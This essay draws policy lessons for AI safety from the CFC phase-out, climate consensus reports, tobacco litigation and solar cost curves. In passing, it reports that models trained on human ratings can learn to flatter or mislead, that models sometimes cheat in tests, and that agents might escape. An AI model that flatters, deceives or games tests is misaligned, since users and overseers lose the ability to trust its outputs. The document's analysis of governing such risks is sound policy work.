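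Governments went further than the cap DuPont wanted. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, they agreed to halve CFC production and consumption by 1998 and to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, still said that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. An international group of scientists called the Ozone Trends Panel then found that ozone levels had already fallen by as much as 3 percent over populated parts of the United States and Europe. Three weeks after Heckert's statement, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported.

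According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), DuPont's first move, in 1986, split an industry that had been united against international limits. Producers that had opposed the treaty to the end, such as France's Atochem, soon accepted it, and rivals began testing the safety of substitutes together. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. The treaty has since stopped 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

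### Substitutes, science or regulation?

People still disagree about why DuPont changed its mind. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that substitutes came first and made regulation possible. DuPont had identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Heckert credited science, saying the company had not hesitated once hard evidence appeared.

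Ted Parson, a legal scholar who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, told Grist (2011) that the story about ready substitutes is wrong. Any competent chemist could have listed a couple of dozen candidates in 1974, but turning a candidate into a product takes much more work. In 1979 DuPont said the alternatives would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research. It told the EPA the same thing in 1986, having done no further work. Parson says the important advances came from early 1988, and that the threat of regulation drove companies to make them. He traces the rumour of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 paper based on interviews with executives at ICI, a British competitor.

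Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, tested these accounts with data. She counted how many American patents and scientific articles each year mentioned 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Her comparison group was molecules with similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. Few patents or articles mentioned the candidates before 1987, and the trend was flat. After the treaty, patents rose by 400 percent and articles by 500 percent relative to the comparison group. A second statistical method gave increases of about 135 and 180 percent.

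The number of patents on substitutes rose gradually after the treaty created a market for them. If companies had been hiding finished substitutes, they would have rushed to patent them, and the number would have jumped at once. The gradual rise is therefore good evidence that companies weren't hiding any. It is weaker evidence that the treaty alone caused the research, because the rise became statistically significant only in 1989, after the Ozone Trends Panel had also reported.

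Maxwell and Briscoe add a commercial motive. The two main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and companies expected to sell the substitutes for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors. No customer would pay that price while CFCs were on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. The existing world market for CFCs was worth $2.7 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

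These explanations mostly apply to different stages. The early chemistry allowed DuPont to accept a cap in 1986 without fearing for its future. The ozone hole made strict regulation likely. Expected regulation then made it worth investing in substitutes. DuPont committed over $30 million to them in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, by Falkner's figures. The March 1988 decision is the hardest to assign to one explanation, because DuPont's managers knew that the panel's findings would also lead governments to tighten the treaty.

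Profit is probably a more convincing explanation in hindsight than it was to the managers at the time. Electronics companies switched to cleaning their circuit boards with water-based solutions, or stopped cleaning them, instead of waiting for DuPont's product. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and limited some substitutes that also damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did.

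### What would replace a dangerous AI model?

Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for coalitions of "the green and the greedy", in which environmentalists ally with companies that expect to gain from a rule. Part of this method already carries over to AI, because frontier developers are divided over regulation. The method also needs a substitute product that gives customers what they want without the danger, and AI lacks one.

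One possible substitute for a general AI system is a set of narrow systems, each good at a single job such as designing proteins or checking code. Another is a general model that its developer can reliably control. A third possibility is to sell evaluation, auditing and security services instead of models. Companies that provide these services earn more if the law requires them, so they could become allies, as makers of CFC substitutes did.

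CFC substitutes had two properties that a safer AI model may lack. Chemists could measure how much ozone each compound destroyed, so governments could write a rule that banned one and allowed another. Nobody can yet measure the safety of an AI model in that way. HFCs also gave customers what they wanted, a coolant that was neither poisonous nor flammable, without the chlorine that destroyed ozone. AI customers pay partly for a model's ability to plan and act independently for a long time, and that ability is also part of what makes the model dangerous.

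The price of a safer model might be less of an obstacle. Suppose a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs. A substitute ten times as expensive would add $18, or less than 4 percent, and few buyers would notice. These numbers are invented, but according to Maxwell and Briscoe, CFCs were a small part of the cost of most products that contained them. A law firm that pays for an AI model is in a similar position, because it spends far more on salaries than on the model. A start-up whose whole product is built on another company's model would notice a higher price immediately.

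A frontier AI developer also has more to lose than DuPont did. DuPont's CFC sales of $600 million a year were only about 2 percent of its revenue, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses and could more easily afford to give up a dangerous model. Yet Meta has been no keener on a coordinated slowdown, so being able to bear the cost is not enough to make a company support one.

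The ozone treaty does offer a useful lesson for AI about starting with a modest rule and tightening it later. Game theorists have argued that countries sign environmental treaties only when compliance is cheap. Dugoua (2025), the published version of the same study, reconciles this with the ozone case. A modest but binding first treaty made companies do research, the research lowered the cost of further cuts, and governments then agreed to stricter ones. A law requiring independent testing of AI models might work similarly. It would create a market for better tests, which could let a government later write a stricter rule that companies could follow.

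DuPont also insisted that the treaty give European producers no advantage, and the treaty's trade restrictions protected complying companies from competitors in countries that stayed out. An AI company that supports a costly rule will want the same protection. But it is much harder to stop people from using a foreign model over the internet than to stop a shipment of CFCs at a border.

### Agreeing on the evidence

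Manufactured doubt works because most people can't judge the science. A *consensus assessment* is a review in which a large group of experts state what the evidence shows and how sure they are of it. Politicians can cite a single document, and a lone dissenter has to explain why the other experts are wrong.

The IPCC also has government delegates approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists write the long chapters and can refuse any change to the summary that contradicts the chapters. This procedure is slow and makes the wording cautious, but a government can't easily dismiss a text that its own delegates accepted.

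There is some evidence that formal assessments of the scientific consensus work. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed the UN climate convention two years later. But less than two years after the IPCC announced that it had detected a human effect on the climate, the US Senate voted unanimously against a treaty like Kyoto. A consensus can make a hazard harder to dispute, but it does much less to settle who should pay for the response.

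The ozone assessments may have influenced companies more directly. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's atmospheric scientist, Mac McFarland, was the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel. When the panel reported, he and a colleague advised the company to cut production, and senior managers accepted the advice in less than a week. It would have been hard for them to dismiss the findings as hostile propaganda because one of their own employees had helped to reach them.

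The closest equivalent in AI is the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Yoshua Bengio leads it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Around a hundred experts worked on each. About 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in.

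This makes the AI report faster and probably franker than an IPCC summary. The writers published two short updates in late 2025 because so much had changed since the first edition, while the IPCC's last full cycle took about eight years. But no government has committed to the text. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, so the country with the most frontier AI developers can ignore the report without contradicting itself.

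AI experts also agree less than climate scientists do. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median was 5 percent for most wordings. An honest assessment of the risk that people lose control of AI therefore has to report this disagreement, and opponents of regulation can quote it.

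The assessment can still be useful, because experts who disagree about extinction can agree that models sometimes cheat in tests, or that a given model can find security flaws. These narrower findings are enough to justify reporting rules and independent tests. If governments approved only a short list of them line by line, they could commit themselves to something without taking eight years.

### Getting documents out of companies

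In an American lawsuit, each side can force the other to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, a process called *discovery*. The public may therefore learn something important from a lawsuit even if the plaintiff loses.

Tobacco is the model case. Smokers began to sue cigarette companies in 1954, and for about forty years the companies defeated or outlasted almost all of them. In 1994 an anonymous source sent some 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's internal papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. State governments were also starting to sue, and in 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states roughly $206 billion over 25 years and to put millions of documents online.

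According to Akselrad and Proctor, the university's Industry Documents Library holds about 150 million pages, which would take even a quick reader thousands of years to read. They built their search tool partly for that reason.

Lawsuits exposed what the cigarette companies knew, but how much they reduced smoking is harder to determine because governments raised taxes and restricted smoking in public places during the same years. The companies' documents came out 45 years after the industry's meeting at the Plaza Hotel, too late to help millions of smokers.

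Climate cases have also moved slowly. American cities, counties and states began a wave of suits against oil companies in 2017, and the two sides then spent years arguing over whether state or federal courts should hear the cases. Much of what the public knows about the oil industry's early research came from journalists and historians who searched archives.

Some AI cases have gone much faster. Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books. The case revealed that the company had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, and in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI has brought out internal emails and sworn testimony about disputes among the company's leaders.

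But companies can also use a settlement to keep their papers private. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company, agreed to settle several cases brought by families, including one brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. A federal judge had allowed her case to go ahead, but because of the settlement, no executive had to testify about it at a trial. The family had every right to accept, but the public lost a chance to see how the company had weighed the risks.

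Litigation has a more basic limit: somebody must already have suffered harm. Nobody can sue over an extinction before it happens, and nobody would be left to sue afterwards. Lawyers could still use a smaller case to find out how a company handles danger in general. If an AI agent damaged an organisation's systems, for instance, the organisation could ask what the developer's managers knew about earlier escapes.

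Employees can speak up before anyone is hurt. But the whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, although the law also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on more general laws, which mostly protect people who report a crime or a breach of a regulation and so are little help if the dangerous practice is legal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 to protect AI workers nationwide, and EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

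Whistleblower protection is among the easiest methods in this section to adopt. It costs companies very little and doesn't depend on how far away the danger is. But it only helps if somebody notices the problem, and OpenAI's employees apparently took almost two months to notice the Medicare breach.

### Can safety become cheap?

In 1975, solar panels cost about 400 times as much as they do now, according to *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay. Solar power is now often cheaper than coal. A utility with no interest in the climate may build a solar farm to save money, and a government can demand clean electricity without asking voters to pay much more for it.

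The fall in price followed a fairly regular pattern. Solar panels have become roughly 20 percent cheaper each time the world's total production has doubled, because manufacturers learn as they build. After n doublings, the price is:

Pₙ = P₀ × 0.8ⁿ

Ten doublings bring the price down to about 11 percent of where it started, and twenty to about 1 percent. Someone had to buy the expensive early panels, and governments paid for many of them, first for satellites and later through subsidies to households and power companies, long before solar could compete.

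The 2023 essay gives reasons to doubt that AI will follow the same course. It predicts that safe AI will probably never be the cheaper option, so an AI company that cares only about money will always be tempted to skip the precautions. It suggests that nuclear non-proliferation may be a better model than clean energy. But it also argues that AI safety would cost very little compared with the trillions of dollars needed to rebuild the world's energy system.

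Some safety research has already been commercially useful. Researchers who wanted AI to follow human wishes helped develop a method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. Companies adopted the method quickly because customers liked the result.

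Training on human ratings rewards answers that look good to the rater, which are not always good answers, so a model can learn to flatter or mislead. This method made AI more useful and easier to sell, but it did not solve the problem of control. Solar panels don't have this weakness, because cheap panels produce electricity that is just as clean as that from expensive ones.

Developers are less likely to voluntarily adopt precautions that only reduce danger. A developer that delays a release for two months of testing loses two months of sales, even if the tests are cheap. Engineers could reduce that loss by making tests faster and automating more of them. Governments could also be the first customers, as they were for solar power, by paying extra for models that have passed an independent examination.

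In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren thinks that political will is scarcer than technical solutions in both fields. She quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who says that researchers now know of about 40 measures that would probably remove much of the problem, and that none of them seems very hard. If he is right, the precautions are already fairly easy and companies need a reason to take them. But if the hard part has yet to be invented, a law can't require it.

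### What climate campaigners advise

Several writers have tried to draw advice for AI safety from the history of climate change. The 2023 essay recommends patience. Its main example is the large American climate law of 2022, whose details came partly from organisations that had spent years designing policies and getting to know politicians. It advises AI safety advocates to build similar organisations before agreeing on exactly what to ask for, and to unite people who worry about spam, jobs and extinction in one movement.

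*Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), by someone who has worked on climate change for most of their career, focuses on mistakes. Campaigners treated 1.5 °C of warming as a cliff edge, although scientists had never said it was one. When 2024 became the first full year above that level, the campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. According to the essay, arguments about exactly when AGI will arrive carry the same danger.

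Another mistake was to treat adaptation as giving up on prevention. For years, many climate campaigners disliked talking about sea walls or heat plans because they thought it would weaken the case for cutting emissions. For AI, adaptation could mean repairing vulnerable software or preparing hospitals for an attack. Adaptation becomes more important as more developers learn to build dangerous models, because no government can then hope to stop them all.

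The essay also warns that a crisis seldom produces change unless a movement is ready to use it. It argues that AI governance has plenty of policy ideas but no broad movement yet. It suggests building one by talking about everyday concerns, and cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 percent of respondents worried about job losses and 27 percent about AI escaping control.

This advice is plausible, but a movement that grows by talking about jobs may win laws about jobs rather than laws that address catastrophic risks. Voters who dislike data centres have already passed dozens of measures against them, none of which makes a model less likely to deceive its users. AI safety advocates would need to show people how everyday and catastrophic problems call for some of the same rules, such as independent testing.

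The economist Martin Weitzman argued that even an unlikely catastrophe can justify strong climate policy if it would be bad enough. An article in Resources, a magazine about environmental and energy policy, applies this argument to AI. It also discusses practical measures such as local benefits for towns that host data centres, help for workers who lose their jobs, and a public fund to share the profits. Oil-producing places such as Norway and Alaska have funds of this kind. These funds make the public richer, but they also give voters a financial interest in the industry, which could make it harder for the government to slow it down if that becomes necessary.

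None of these writers tests their advice. They know what climate campaigners did and roughly how things turned out, but not what would have happened if the campaigners had acted differently, so their lessons are best treated as guesses informed by experience. The oldest work, a 2023 essay, also looks optimistic now, because it describes the tide as "finally turning" on climate change and the United States has since repealed much of its climate regulation.

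### Is there enough time?

All three pieces acknowledge that AI may develop much faster than climate change. *Notes from the other existential risk* observes that AI safety advocates may not have the years that climate scientists had to build a consensus. The article in Resources says that some experts expect catastrophic risks from AI within several years, while the worst climate risks are decades or centuries away.

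The older methods were certainly slow:

| Method | Start | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the CFC industry | Ozone hypothesis, 1974 | DuPont agrees to stop production, 1988 | 14 |
| Consensus assessment | IPCC founded, 1988 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 9 |
| Tobacco lawsuits | First cases, 1954 | Settlement with 46 states, 1998 | 44 |
| Cheap solar power | Early panels, 1975 | Often cheaper than coal, by 2023 | 48 |

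If general AI arrives in about 2032, as Metaculus forecasters expect, no method in the table would be ready in time at its original speed. Some would be ready by the later dates that other experts give.

The totals are partly misleading, though, because much of that time was idle. DuPont did almost no research on substitutes between about 1980 and 1986. After the ozone hole appeared, governments needed little more than two years to agree a treaty, and DuPont gave up CFCs six months later. Tobacco companies spent forty years denying the dangers of their products, whereas several AI companies have already admitted the dangers of theirs. Solar power is the hardest to speed up, because its price fell as manufacturers built factories and learned from making panels.

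Companies could replace CFCs fairly quickly after 1988 because chemists had identified possible substitutes in the 1970s, when nobody wanted to buy them. The equivalent for AI would be tests that a regulator could apply at short notice, which would be useful whether sudden demand for them comes in three years or thirty.
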